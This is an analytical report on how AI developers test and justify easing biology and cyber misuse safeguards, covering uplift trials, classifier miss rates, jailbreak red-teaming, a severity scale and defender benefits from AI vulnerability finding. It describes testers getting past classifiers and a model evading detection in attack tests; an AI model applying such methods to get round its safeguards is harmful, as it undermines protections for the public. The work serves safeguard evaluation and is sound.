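Testing a model alone is more useful in cyber than in biology, because an attacker can hand the whole job to the model. What the model achieves alone is therefore roughly the least that a competent attacker could achieve with it. But besides finding flaws, an attacker has to choose a victim, avoid detection and turn access into money or damage. In Irregular's tests, Astra evaded detection 52% of the time, compared with 51% for its predecessor. Astra may therefore have improved less as a tool for attacking a well-defended organisation than its gains in finding flaws suggest.

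### Capability thresholds and the Astra assessment

Developers use such tests to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, which is a level of ability at which their own policies require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two such levels, High and Critical. A model reaches the Critical level in cyber if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems without human help.
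- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. On 1 September it concluded that Astra was the first of its models to do so. The supervised tests were important evidence. Astra worked with up to 64 copies of itself, and the experts could not suggest ideas or steer it away from dead ends. It needed 29 hours to break into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. It gained control of the operating system within 12 hours.

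Whether this amounts to "many" well-protected systems is a matter of judgement. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of its seven hardest challenges. Both accounts can be right, since they used different targets and OpenAI gave the model a great deal of time and computing power. It makes sense to base decisions about safeguards on the more worrying result, because one successful attack on a major browser shows that the ability exists, even if attacks elsewhere fail.

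The biology assessment is less direct. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology, meaning that it could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Astra passed the warning level on three of four tests, all of them sets of questions that the model answered alone. On one of the three, it answered 63% correctly, below the warning level of 80%, and passed only because OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, which raised the score to 90%. This is a reasonable precaution, since a model may be able to answer questions it refuses. But the resulting score is an upper estimate of what Astra can answer, and it doesn't measure what a novice could do with the model's help. OpenAI acknowledges that laboratory trials may change the conclusion.

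Crossing a threshold is a good reason to strengthen safeguards, but it is little help in deciding how much to loosen them afterwards. That decision depends on how much more an attacker would achieve than under the current restrictions, whereas a threshold describes what a model can do with few restrictions. Staying below a threshold doesn't show that an easing is safe either, because thresholds mark broad levels of danger and an easing can add risk within a level.

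### What a null result can support

A finding that AI made no significant difference applies only to the models tested. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026 but tested models from the summer of 2025, which were about a year old when Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks in August. Zhang's novices scored 27.7% on a virology test using 2025 models, and Astra, working alone, later scored 57.8% on the questions it did not refuse. It is unknown how much of that improvement would carry over to a laboratory, but it makes the earlier null result a poor guide to what newer models can do.

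Faster trials would help only partly. According to METR, preparing the laboratory trial took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. The commentary proposes a large trial about every six months, with quicker tests of each model in between. It adds that this works only if the developer can reverse a release and a few months of extra risk would be tolerable. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, which is little compared with the cost of developing a leading model, so a shortage of experienced staff is the bigger obstacle.

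A finding of "no significant difference" also doesn't rule out a real difference. The laboratory trial's success counts are compatible with AI adding up to about 7 percentage points to a novice's chance of finishing. In the earlier example of an attack that would cost $5 billion, easing the restrictions broke even at an added chance of 0.38 points. The two figures measure different things, since finishing the trial's tasks is far from carrying out an attack, but they show how much uncertainty such a trial leaves.

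*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends a stricter standard, in which researchers choose the smallest effect that would be worrying and recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. If they find no significant effect, they should also run an equivalence test, which checks whether the plausible range of effects lies within limits they fixed beforehand. The laboratory pilot described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) aimed instead to learn how different people use AI and where it helps or misleads them. Small, detailed studies suit that purpose and can reveal a danger nobody had thought to measure, but they cannot set an upper limit on the added risk.

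A trial can measure AI's average effect precisely and still miss a rare danger. Suppose AI enables one novice in 100 to succeed and makes no difference to the rest. A trial with 77 people in its AI group would have a 46% chance of including no such person in that group. Volunteers recruited near universities may also differ from people who want to cause harm and are willing to spend years on it. A trial can therefore reasonably show that a model doesn't make an attack easy for most people, but it can't rule out that someone would use the model to cause a catastrophe.

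### The missing comparison

Most of these experiments compare AI with no AI, or a new model with an old one. Easing restrictions changes the safeguards on a model people can already use, so the relevant comparison is between that model before and after the change.

The laboratory trial gives an indirect answer for the models it tested, because its AI group used them without classifiers. If an unfiltered model adds little to what people can do with the internet, then removing the filters should add no more than that, provided that the filtered model does not leave people worse off than having no AI. But this upper limit is only as precise as the trial itself, and it stops applying when a stronger model arrives.

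OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 with a specialised biology version that is trained not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and is available only to approved organisations. On a test of finding mistakes in laboratory work, the permissive version scored 53.3% and the ordinary one 44.1%. On another such test, the permissive version scored slightly lower, 36.4% against 37.3%. It had also received extra biology training, so the effect of refusing less cannot be separated from the effect of that training. The tests involved no human participants, so they did not measure how much more a person could do with the permissive version.

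A better trial is possible because some developers already run one model under two sets of safeguards, as Anthropic did when it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Researchers could recruit novices and trained biologists, then randomly assign people within each group to the restricted or the eased setting. Everyone would also have the internet and the best open-weight model, because real attackers have them. Any difference in results between the settings would then directly measure marginal risk. The tasks would be harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, including some that the easing newly allows and some that it should still block. Participants could try to get around the safeguards, as an attacker would.

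Before the trial, the developer would set a margin, the largest extra uplift it would accept. It would ease the restriction only if the upper end of the plausible range for the extra uplift fell below that margin. An unclear result would count against easing the restriction, so a developer couldn't get the answer it wanted by running a small trial.

The margin should follow from the harm that the developer is trying to prevent. If one in ten people who finish the trial's tasks could go on to complete an attack, the 0.38-point limit for a $5 billion loss allows a margin of no more than 3.8 points on those tasks. The number of people needed is then roughly:

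*People in each setting = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (1.645 + 1.645)² / margin²*

Here *p* is the share of people expected to succeed in either setting. The two values of 1.645 limit the chance of approving an easing that adds as much as the margin to 5%, and give a 95% chance of approving one that adds nothing. If 6% of novices succeed, as in the laboratory trial, the numbers are:

| Largest acceptable increase in success | Novices needed in each setting |
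|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | About 120 |
| 3.8 points (a $5 billion loss) | About 850 |
| 1 point | About 12,200 |
| 0.19 points (a $100 billion loss) | About 340,000 |

A trial with the 3.8-point margin would need about 1,700 novices, eleven times as many as the largest laboratory trial so far. Running it would be hard, but a group of developers and governments could plausibly do it if they shared the cost. No trial could meet the margin for a $100 billion loss.

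Recruiting thousands of biologists for the expert arm is unrealistic, and many would succeed without AI. Researchers could instead measure how much time the eased setting saves experts or how many errors it helps them avoid. These measures need fewer people, though it is harder to say how many hours saved would be too many. An expert arm is still worth having because experts can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions, so they could gain from an easing that doesn't help novices.

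The cyber version would cost much less. A developer could run the model thousands of times under both settings, against a wide range of simulated and real systems, with another AI system playing an attacker who tries to get past the safeguards. People would mainly need to check that the simulated attacker was as resourceful as a real one. OpenAI already has half of the data, because the ExploitBench results it published for Astra came from the version with fewer cyber restrictions, which it offers to approved defenders. Running the same tests on the default version, with the same effort to get around its safeguards, would show how much the default version's extra restrictions limit attackers.

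Such trials have no settled standard yet. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, has published draft guidance on evaluating uplift and is taking comments until 22 February 2027. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests that government AI institutes keep confidential registers where researchers record their plans before collecting data. A developer could also register its margin there, so that outsiders could confirm it had not changed the margin after seeing the result. The developer would not have to publish details that might help an attacker.

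## Tests of the safeguards that remain after an easing

An uplift trial measures what people can do with the answers they get. A developer also needs to know how many harmful requests still get answered, and an easing can unintentionally raise that number. Anthropic published two easings in 2026, one in biology and one in cyber, with very different amounts of evidence about how many harmful requests were answered.

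### The biology change of August 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June with almost all biology requests blocked, because building a more precise filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It replaced the filter on 7 August. To do so, it rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, using comments from experts inside and outside the company, then updated the training data to match and retrained the classifier. Questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology now mostly reach Fable 5, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker Opus 5.

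The main published result, from August, was a fall of about 85% in biology fallbacks, the switches to a weaker model. That figure counts every biology fallback, including those on dangerous requests. Less than four weeks later, in September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied the 85% figure only to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine, reporting that the classifier fires that much less often on them. Neither figure measures how many harmful requests get through.

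| Classifier | All requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 8,000 | 7,902 | 98 | 2 |
| New, if it is more accurate | 1,200 | 1,102 | 98 | 2 |
| New, if it is merely more permissive | 1,200 | 1,140 | 60 | 40 |

Both new classifiers block 85% fewer requests, but one misses twenty times as many harmful requests as the other. Counting only blocked harmless requests doesn't distinguish the two, since those fall by about 86% in both cases. Harmful requests are so rare that they hardly affect either figure.

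Anthropic published no miss rate for the old or the new biology classifier, no results from attempts to get past the new one and no outside test. It also didn't say what finding would make it restore the old filter. The system card for Fable 5.1, which has the same biology safeguards, doesn't provide this information either. It has sections on how well the cyber classifiers work but none on the biology classifiers, and its biology tests mostly measure what the model can do without those classifiers.

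The change may well be safe, because a question about a cholesterol result has little to do with weapons work. But a miss rate would show whether the classifier lets through only such questions. Anthropic also judged that Fable 5 could give a weapon maker significant help, so this easing could lead to a worse outcome than the cyber one, yet it came with less published evidence.

### The cyber change in Fable 5.1

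Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and reported 60% fewer false positives in cyber. It also told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. These claims differ because an intervention can be a correct block. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described both the 60% and the 85% as fewer interventions.

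The baseline for the 60% fall is also unclear. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on 1 July after a brief suspension, it added a classifier that it said flagged more harmless coding requests than before. The launch page for Fable 5.1 compares it with "the previous safeguards", while the system card compares it with Fable 5 at launch. If the baseline is the July safeguards, part of the fall only reverses that month's tightening.

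Even a clear figure can mislead users whose work is unusual. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US took this for a 5% false-positive rate and reported that the safeguards blocked legitimate security work much more often. But the figure covers all users' sessions, and most users presumably don't use the model for security. The safeguards could trigger in half of a security team's sessions while the overall average stayed below 5%.

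Part of the September fall came from the new rule on source code rather than from better accuracy. Under that rule, Fable 5.1 may search source code for flaws but may not write exploits for them. The July rules barred searches for flaws that other widely available models could not find, but the new rule does not. After Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify flaws in June, Anthropic trained a classifier to stop it, but it counted the same behavior as allowed when an outside tester got Fable 5.1 to do it.

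Anthropic's capability tests give some support for drawing the line between finding flaws and exploiting them. In tests on about 830 entry points in open-source software, Mythos 5.1, the same model with its safeguards off, found a flaw in 78.7% of trials, compared with 79.4% for Opus 5, which the public could already use to find flaws. But Mythos 5.1 took control of the program on 17 targets, compared with 4 for Opus 5. In a test on the Firefox browser, it built working exploits in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 131 for Opus 5.

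So the new rule allows the skill in which the newer model adds least and blocks the one in which it adds most. But the open-source test counts any memory-safety crash as finding a flaw, so it could miss an advantage in finding subtler flaws, and the July rule was meant to keep that advantage from attackers.

| Evidence about the new filter | Biology, August | Cyber, Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in blocks | About 85% | About 60% |
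| Share of harmful requests caught | "Generally" triggers; no figure | At the ceiling of Anthropic's test |
| Resistance to attack, old filter against new | Not published | Similar, against an automated attacker |
| Outside testing | Experts commented on the rules; no test reported | Three companies |
| Government testing | None reported | None reported |
| Result that would reverse the change | None stated | None stated |

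### Fixed sets of harmful requests

The simplest safeguard test runs a fixed set of harmful requests through the classifier and counts how many it catches. The developer should hold the set out of the classifier's training data. Otherwise a high score may show only that the classifier was trained on those requests.

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers on examples from the prohibited and high-risk classes and reports that they "fully saturate" the test, meaning they caught practically everything. In describing the test, Anthropic doesn't say how many examples it used or whether they were held out. The number matters because, by the earlier rule of thumb, no misses in 100 examples could still mean a miss rate of about 3%, while no misses in 3,000 would suggest a rate below 0.1%.

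A test is also a poor way to judge an easing if the old and new classifiers both catch every example, because the examples are too easy to reveal a difference between the classifiers. The test set needs harder examples, particularly ones close to the boundary that the easing moved.

Tests also need to define a catch carefully, because a count of flagged attempts doesn't show whether the attacker gained something useful before the flag. Anthropic ran Fable 5's classifiers on 410 attempts to build browser exploits, and they flagged 407, but on average only after 27 turns, or steps of work by the model. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic says only that the classifiers "consistently fire" on its capability tests, so outsiders can't compare the two models on this measure.

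A direct comparison of the old and new classifiers would be cheap, because it needs no volunteers and a computer could finish it in hours. Suppose the old classifier misses 1% of harmful requests and the developer wants to be confident that the new one misses no more than 2%. By the formula used above for uplift trials, about 2,100 requests for each classifier would be enough, and the developer would probably need fewer if it ran the same requests through both. A developer that worries that publishing miss rates by topic might show attackers which topics to target could publish the overall rate and give the details to a government institute.

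### Attackers with a time budget

Real attackers adapt when the filter blocks them rather than working from a fixed list, so developers also hire people to try to break it. They usually measure how much time and skill a break takes. Anthropic expects its cyber classifiers to hold up for several days of continuous attack by top experts, though it doesn't expect them to be perfect.

AISI began testing the launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards in June and was still testing when Anthropic released the model. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack but could not reliably get it to complete a long task. The safeguards therefore partly met Anthropic's expectation, though AISI cautioned that its testers spent some of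 the time adapting their methods and that the hours taken do not measure the safeguards' relative strength.

Another partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks against the same launch version, and Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single requests. Both results can be right, because a filter can stop every published jailbreak and still fail against a new one. Testing with known jailbreaks is useful for checking whether an easing has made old attacks work again, but it provides little evidence about what a skilled attacker could find.

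Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each flaw they find, bring in many more people. By 5 June, participants in a public bounty run by Anthropic and the security company Gray Swan had made about 100,000 attempts on safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. They found no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on a single task. A private competition on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded.

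Anthropic estimates that the 100,000 attempts took about 1,000 hours, an average of 36 seconds each. Most were probably quick tries, not the sustained work that AISI's testers did. Participants also had no access to the programming interface that attackers could use to automate their attempts. The bounty is therefore better evidence that the safeguards will stop casual users than that they will stop determined experts.

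Automated attackers make it easier to repeat a test after an easing. Anthropic has an AI system that tries to get a safeguarded model to complete cyber tasks, such as building ransomware in a sealed test environment. In June, the system completed 5% of its tasks against Fable 5, compared with 57% against Opus 4.8 and 73% against Opus 4.7. Anthropic later changed some of the tasks, so it ran the revised test eight times each on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 instead of comparing Fable 5.1 with the June figure. It found the two models similarly resistant. Of the tests in either easing, this comes closest to a proper before-and-after comparison, but it covers only the attacks that the attacking model can devise.

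Three companies also attacked Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards from outside:

- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. It got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone and found no universal jailbreak.
- 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon.
- Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. It got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones.

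In four of Trajectory Labs' sessions, the testers produced a working exploit, with a weaker model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic expects weaker models would do about as well by themselves, which would mean Fable 5.1 added little. That is plausible, but Anthropic reports no test of it. Trajectory Labs could have checked by giving its testers the same tasks and time with only the weaker model.

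This list includes no government testers. Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 don't include a repeat of AISI's test, even though AISI got through part of the old filter within hours. CAISI did test Fable 5's safeguards before and after the July tightening. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agree both versions are "extraordinarily strong", but it gives no figures for judging a later easing.

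### From test results to a decision

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for turning such tests into a decision:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they must stop.
2. List the safeguards, including those that control who gets access and those that keep the others effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, using third parties to collect or assess it.
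4. Plan regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and share the reasoning with outsiders.

A test of safeguards starts with what they are required to prevent, because that determines what counts as a failure. When Anthropic introduced stronger weapons safeguards in May 2025, it said they were meant to stop extended help with a whole weapons project, beyond what was possible without AI. They were not meant to stop someone from extracting a single commonly available fact, so a tester who gets one has not shown that the safeguards fail. Anthropic also said in the announcement that it could loosen them if it found the model less dangerous than it had feared. Neither easing in 2026 came with a statement of what finding would justify tightening the filter again.

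A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example for a hypothetical AI assistant. Expert testers estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. An "uplift model" then combines their estimate with capability tests and an analysis of likely attackers to estimate how much misuse the safeguards prevent.

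Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 people a year want the model's help with a serious attack. Getting past the safeguards takes 40 hours, and the developer estimates that 2 of the 50 would persist that long. After an easing it takes 20 hours, and the developer estimates that 5 would persist. In the earlier example of an attack that would cost $5 billion, each attacker with access added $100 million of expected harm, so the three extra attackers would add $300 million. The developer could compare that with the expected benefit to defenders before deciding.

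The estimate of how many attackers would persist is the weakest part, because no safeguard test measures it. It is also difficult to judge how well the layers work together, since AISI's example tests them separately and then combines the results. If a classifier misses 5% of attackers and account monitoring misses 20%, only 1% get past both, provided the two kinds of miss are unrelated. But people skilled enough to beat the classifier may also know how to avoid notice, so as many as 5% could get past both.

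A safety case is still better than a general assurance that a classifier works, because outsiders can see and dispute each assumption, such as an estimate that 4% of attackers would persist. The AISI example also requires the developer to keep estimating the risk after release, for instance through a bug bounty, and to strengthen the safeguards or change the deployment if the risk becomes unacceptable.

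### How severe is a jailbreak?

Counting jailbreaks is a poor way to track safeguards, because a jailbreak that releases a harmless fact matters much less than one that automates an attack. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | What scores low or high |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Zero if it adds nothing; 4 if the output matches a domain expert's and could do severe harm |
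| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | Zero if it works on only one vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | High if the model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Zero if finding it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret; full marks if it is public |

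The scores add up to a level: none (0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) or critical (4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the calculated level, for example if the jailbreak has revealed a dangerous new flaw in widely used software or if no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it.

The floor limits a developer's temptation to play down bad news, but reviewers still have a lot of discretion on the first axis, capability gain. If they judge that a jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, they set the level at zero without scoring the other axes. An outside check on the scale should therefore concentrate on capability gain.

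Capability gain also changes over time. The jailbreak in the earlier Log4Shell example would score zero on this scale today but would have scored higher in December 2021, even though the flaw in the safeguards is the same.

This makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it can mislead people who use the scale to judge an easing. A developer's record could improve from one quarter to the next only because its rivals had released stronger models. As with the drifting baseline described earlier, the remedy is to score old and new jailbreaks against the same fixed set of tools. Scores can also rise, because a jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps secret becomes more severe if it leaks.

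Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but this does not rule out one at the lower "high" level. The severity scale also covers only cyber and would need changes before it could work for biology. A secret technique that takes months to find scores zero for discoverability, but a single group that found it might cause a catastrophe.

### Who writes and marks the tests

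Developers mostly write and grade their own safeguard tests. Anthropic, for example, decides which requests count as harmful, trains the classifier to block them and often uses a language model to grade the results. It also decides whether a break reported by an outsider counts as one. Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks for Fable 5.1. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that one was permitted work and that the other 10 consisted of requests its policy allows.

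That judgement may be correct, but Anthropic had a commercial interest in it. According to Axios, frequent interventions were a major complaint among developers, and the head of one company said they were among the reasons his users wanted to rely less on Claude. Even an honest developer under that pressure could choose an easy test or give itself the benefit of the doubt. It would help to agree before testing starts on what counts as a break, and to let the testers do the scoring.

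Outside testers bring methods that the developer hasn't thought of, as AISI's quick progress against Fable 5 suggests. But the developer often pays them, decides how long they get and publishes their results in its own system card. A fairer comparison of two filters would give the same testers equal time on each, without telling them which one was eased, and let them publish the results themselves.

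It is also useful to check that the filter is running, as well as attacking it, since even a perfect classifier does nothing when it is switched off. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its biological weapons classifiers had not run on contractors' traffic between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this more serious than the findings that had dominated the news coverage. Testers who attacked the public product could not have noticed the gap, because finding it requires access to the company's records.

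METR has had access of that kind for a different risk. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, drew on passages redacted from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. A reviewer with similar access could check the miss rates behind an easing without publishing anything useful to attackers. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports, but Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it had not done so for the August report.

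In June, Anthropic promised to give the US government early access to the safeguards on models that significantly advance the frontier, so officials could test them before release. It also promised to share new safeguards that it builds in response to jailbreaks. Neither promise clearly covers a classifier that the company retrains between releases to block less, as it did with the biology filter in August.

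## Measuring whether defenders benefit

Safeguard tests address the harm that easing restrictions might do, but the earlier worked example only assumed the benefit, at $2,000 a year for each defender admitted. In cybersecurity, access protects people only after several steps. A defender finds a flaw, someone verifies that it is real, and the software's maintainer receives a report and writes a patch. Users then install the patch, and an attack that relied on the flaw fails. Developers mostly publish figures for the early steps, which are the easiest to count.

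### Where the published figures fall

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 by giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to search critical software for flaws. By late May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) later reported at least 129,000 flaws that partners verified between April and July, and 5,500 more from Anthropic's own scans of open-source software. More than 33,000 of these had so far been rated high or critical. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced a larger scheme for vetted users with three levels of access.

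OpenAI's Codex Security produced nearly 800 critical and more than 10,500 high-severity findings during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI unveils Codex Security to automate code security reviews* (2026). By April it had contributed to the 3,000 serious fixes mentioned earlier. In June, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reported that people had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed and an automatic check had classed more than 500,000 as fixed. The June figures aren't limited to serious flaws, so they can't be compared directly with the April figure. The automatic count is also weaker evidence than the count of findings people marked as fixed, because a flaw can disappear from a scan when a programmer deletes or moves the code.

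| Step | Anthropic's open-source scans, to November | Glasswing partners | Codex Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 37,966 candidates | – | Over 11,000 critical or high by March |
| Verified | 6,009 of the 6,376 reviewed | At least 129,000, April to July | – |
| Reported | 5,087 | Partners often own the code | Customers often own the code |
| Patched | 629 | 271 by Mozilla in one version of Firefox | Over 3,000 critical or high by April; over 70,000 of any severity by June |
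| Patch installed | – | – | – |
| Attack prevented | – | One fraudulent bank transfer | – |

### What happened to the reported flaws

The open-source figures are the most useful because outsiders can follow them from one step to the next. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) lists 5,087 flaws reported to 680 projects by 2 November, with 629 (12%) known to be patched. On 22 May, it showed 97 patches out of 1,596 reports, as Coopersmith (2026) noted at the time in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Since then, maintainers have patched about 100 flaws a month. At that pace, the remaining 4,458 would take nearly four years, though some of those reports will turn out to be wrong.

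VulnCheck, a security company that tracks exploited flaws, counted far fewer fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It found only 217, with 15 added since September. Its count came from Anthropic's ledger, a list of individual findings in which Anthropic withholds most details until a flaw's disclosure period ends. A patched flaw probably stays listed as merely "disclosed" until then. The dashboard's count of patches rose by 208, from 421 to 629, over roughly the same two months. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) compared VulnCheck's audit with the dashboard and also concluded that part of VulnCheck's criticism rests on a misreading.

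Still, 12% is low, and the time to patch is easy to understate. In May, Anthropic wrote that a serious bug found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks on average to patch. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious bugs reported to them. If the average covers only finished patches, it leaves out the other 455. Suppose a maintainer receives ten reports on the same day, patches two after two weeks and still has eight open after three months. The average for finished patches would be two weeks, even though most of the bugs had already waited more than three months.

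Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number in May: most reports were recent, some maintainers patch without announcing it, and the people who fix open-source software were already overloaded. The first reason has weakened with time, but the third has not. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down its reports. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90% of the code added in a year.

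Checking the findings also takes up maintainers' scarce time. In October, Anthropic launched a scanner that lets maintainers request findings and check them themselves. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for all the findings, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports and had gone through 34 by early November. He rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to decide on nine. One project can't establish a general error rate, but it shows that maintainers spend time on mistaken reports. If each unverified report took two hours to check, 5,000 of them would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. A fair estimate of the benefit to defenders would subtract the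 time spent checking.

Companies with paid security teams have a similar problem. *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 214 experts in which nearly half of large firms closed or shelved findings that nobody had verified. Extra findings are of little use to such a firm unless it also gets help checking them. OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme tries to provide this help by paying researchers to check findings, remove duplicates and work on patches with maintainers. Its first five-day sprint produced hundreds of issues to review and dozens of accepted patches.

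### How large counts inflate the benefit

The 629 patches are 1.7% of the candidates Claude produced, 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported and 17% of the reports that maintainers acknowledged. Critics tend to use the 1.7% figure, which is unfair because maintainers never saw most of the candidates. A developer could prefer the 17% figure, which leaves out every maintainer who was too busy to reply. OpenAI's June figures for Codex Security give the number of fixes but not the number of findings, so readers can't calculate a percentage from them.

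Anthropic's 94.2% accuracy figure is the share of reviewed findings that outside security firms judged to be real. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers will not fix. It also covers only reviewed findings, and 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without an outside review. VulnCheck cites curl's rejections as a reason to doubt the 94.2%, but both figures can be right, because a real bug may pose no security risk and curl's maintainer was checking reports that had come through the new scanner.

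Duplicates can inflate a count of flaws when a developer finds the same flaw several times, as Anthropic did. Between September and November, the number of entries marked as duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 to about 1,650, and Anthropic lowered its total of reported flaws as a result. Anthropic uses the label for repeats of its own findings, though VulnCheck took the rise as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first.

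Defenders benefit less when someone else has already found the flaw, as sometimes happens. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck also noted a case in which the security company AISLE had found a flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. Reports of such flaws can be accurate and still protect nobody. If someone else would have found a flaw a month later, finding it now benefits defenders only for that month.

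Claude's severity ratings also inflate the count of serious flaws. Among findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers might underrate flaws in their own work, but outside firms also lowered many of Claude's ratings. In May, the firms reviewed flaws that had been rated serious and confirmed that rating for 62.4% of them. Anyone reporting a total of "high and critical" flaws should therefore say who rated them.

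The October totals have a different weakness because they come from a survey of a limited number of partners. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That may be right, but partners with a lot to report may have been more likely to answer, and multiplying their results would then overstate the total.

The partners were also unusual before they joined. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the 150 or so that joined in June as organisations whose code, if attacked, could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Each fix they make protects many people, so the first 200 partners probably brought more benefit than the next 200 will. Their results are a poor guide to how much a small water company would benefit.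 It might gain more from each flaw it finds, because it has no experts who would otherwise find them, or it might gain nothing, because it has nobody to fix them.

### From patches to prevented attacks

A published patch protects only the people who install it, and Anthropic warns on its dashboard that it doesn't know how widely patches have been installed. Zorz (2026) reports in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* that between 86% and 97% of open serious flaws at 1,293 firms were more than 90 days old. Firms could patch most flaws quickly and still have figures like these. Suppose a firm discovers 100 flaws a month, fixes 95 of them after a week and never fixes the other five. After four years, about 86% of its open flaws will be more than 90 days old, because the unfixed ones pile up. To learn how fast firms patch, researchers have to follow flaws from the day they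 become known.

The closest data on prevented attacks come from flaws that attackers did use. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports confirmed attacks on 14 of 1,061 published flaws found with AI, or 1.3%, which is close to the rate for all flaws in the first half of the year. If the same 1.3% rate applied to the 629 open-source patches, about eight of them would have closed flaws that attackers were going to use.

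The estimate of eight is very rough. Attackers often start using a flaw only after its publication, so the exploitation rate may be lower for flaws that would have stayed unknown. The rate may rise if attackers get better tools. One of the eight could also matter more than the other 621 patches together. But the estimate shows why the number of flaws fixed is so far from the number of attacks prevented.

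Attackers targeted 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws that Anthropic found, and VulnCheck treats this low rate as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. But the rate could equally be low because users installed the patches in time, and we can't tell from the attack data whether a flaw was successfully defended or no attacker wanted to use it.

Industry-wide trends are just as hard to interpret. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 2,500 serious flaws published by 21 notable organisations in July, roughly five times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Part of the rise may come from greater interest in finding bugs. Yet the number of flaws that attackers used within a month of publication has stayed at about 200 per half-year since 2024. Defenders may have kept pace with the extra disclosures, or attackers may already have had more flaws than they could use.

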